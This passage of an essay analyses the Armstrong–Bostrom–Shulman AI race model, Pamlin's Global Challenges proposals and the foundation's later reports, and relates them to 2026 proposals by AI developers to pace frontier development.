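A team that knows it is weak knows it must take risks to win. When everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is only 0.1 ahead and enmity is 1, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. If it went higher, the runner-up could drop its own precautions, overtake it and still have some chance of success.

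Armstrong's summary in *Global Challenges* says that ignorance is safer, but the original paper qualifies this. The table shows that when enmity is lower, it can be safer for teams to know everything than for each to know only its own capability. A footnote adds that secrecy can hinder trust. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

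Pamlin makes the paper harder to use in his probability chapter, where he cites it for two "general factors", "Capability and Compatible goals", and suggests that focusing on such factors may be the only way to reduce the risk. In the paper, "compatible goals" is the heading of the section on enmity between teams, though most readers would take it to mean an AI whose goals are compatible with ours. Armstrong and colleagues also write that people can do little about the relative importance of capability, since the technology largely determines it.

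### How far to trust it

In the model, one team finishes first and nothing the others do afterwards matters. So far the real race has had no such finish. Each release begins another round, in which rivals can retaliate or cooperate.

The model also assumes that safety always slows teams down. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion listed under *ai arms race* objects that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world, which would limit how much safety they could give up to win the race. If an AI needed a safety level of 0.6 to work at all, the chance of disaster for our first two teams would be 40% instead of 50%. The commenter also suggests adding a government regulator to the model.

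The model may also be too optimistic because it assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A team that underestimated the danger would take fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving every pair of teams the same enmity. The percentages therefore mean little as forecasts. I trust the direction of enmity's effects more than the result about information, which changes with the details.

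In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to the ignorant case, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now publish test results for their models, so they know much more about how they compare with each other.

### Pacing the race

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing to take fewer risks than they would under competition. They would also favour lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

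In 2026 two leading developers made proposals of this kind. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

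The model suggests that a delay by one company can be worthwhile even if its rivals carry on. If one of our two teams commits to a safety level of 0.6, the other does best at about 0.56, because it no longer has to cut safety as far to compete. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 42%, and even the careful team does slightly better than before. The commitment has to be credible, though, because the careful team would gain by quietly breaking it.

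OpenAI's proposal is closer to the agreement that Armstrong and colleagues envisioned. It requires a shared measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested measuring how well a language model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) but argued that the measure is easy to game. In the race model, publishing capabilities without an agreement usually makes the race more dangerous, so the figures are worth sharing mainly if they help sustain an agreement.

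### Pamlin's ten general proposals

Pamlin ends *Global Challenges* with ten proposals for all the risks, none of them specific to AI. He proposes leadership networks of governments, companies and researchers, a global risk indicator within the United Nations system, and possibly a Global Risk Organisation. He also calls for better risk assessments, early warning systems and tools for visualising complex systems. Finally, he wants people to report the whole probability distribution, pay more attention to extreme events, describe extreme risks in clearer language, and reward those who act early.

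Most of these proposals suit risks that build up slowly. An AI that improved itself within days would leave little time for a warning system to collect data or for a network to meet. The warning system could still be useful if it watched for events that would come before a sudden rise in an AI's abilities. Pamlin wants it to track decisions, investments and changes in the law as well as changes in the physical world. A large investment in computing, or a decision to let AI systems run research unsupervised, could trigger a warning while people still had time to act.

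The proposal on extreme events fits a sudden risk best. Pamlin suggests using methods from security policy and finance to plan for rapid action, and preparing strategies for more decisive steps if the probability of an infinite impact rises. For example, governments could agree in advance on what would make them halt a training run. The Global Risk Organisation would help less at first, because Pamlin would start with a centre that gathers knowledge and develops proposals but has no mandate to carry them out.

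The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of 0–10%, and Pamlin worries that readers will think they can ignore such risks. People might call a 10% chance of attending a lecture low, he writes, but nobody would say that about the risk of a crash if one flight in ten crashed. The same concern applies to his AI estimate, which also has a range of 0–10% and so would be "very unlikely" on the panel's scale.

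### The foundation's later reports

The Global Challenges Foundation later published a series called *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The 2018 edition keeps much of Armstrong's argument. It warns that a highly competent AI with misaligned goals could be catastrophic, and compares humanity to ants whose hill lies in the path of a hydroelectric project. It also warns of development races "that cut corners on safety". The AI chapter gives no probability of catastrophe, only experts' estimates of when AI might match or surpass people.

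The chapter sets a priority, which Armstrong had not done. It suggests that the most effective short-term strategy may be more support for AI safety organisations, along with government grants for safety research. By then there were many more of these organisations. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, had given $7 million to 37 research teams in 2015. The chapter's list of safety initiatives also includes OpenAI and DeepMind, which were both building advanced AI.

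*Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* and *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* still class AI as an "emerging risk". Both acknowledge that AI might not seem an immediate concern. But they note that climate change and nuclear weapons were unknown a century earlier, and that responding late to climate change had made it much more dangerous.

The 2026 edition covers a narrower subject, AI in military decision-making. Garcia (2025), in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, focuses on systems that analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. She fears they will leave less time for human judgement and, if states connect them to nuclear command, cause false alarms or weaken deterrence. She does not discuss an AI that escapes control to pursue its own goals. The report's foreword does not explain the change, saying only that each risk has an article on "a specific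 theme".

Armstrong's diagram included AI warfare, and he thought military AIs might have more safeguards than others. Garcia is less hopeful and warns that competition may push states to deploy them before testing them properly. International rules remain weak. A United Nations expert group has met periodically since 2017 without producing a binding agreement, and more than 50 states have endorsed a declaration on responsible military use of AI, but it is voluntary.

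Garcia also wants more openness between rivals, which seems to contradict the race model. She argues that secrecy about military AI encourages states to assume the worst, which intensifies the arms race. The model leaves this out, because its ignorant teams do not overestimate one another. It also treats enmity as fixed, while Garcia expects openness to build trust. In the two-team case, full openness raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% if the teams' enmity is unchanged, but lowers it to 42% if their enmity halves.
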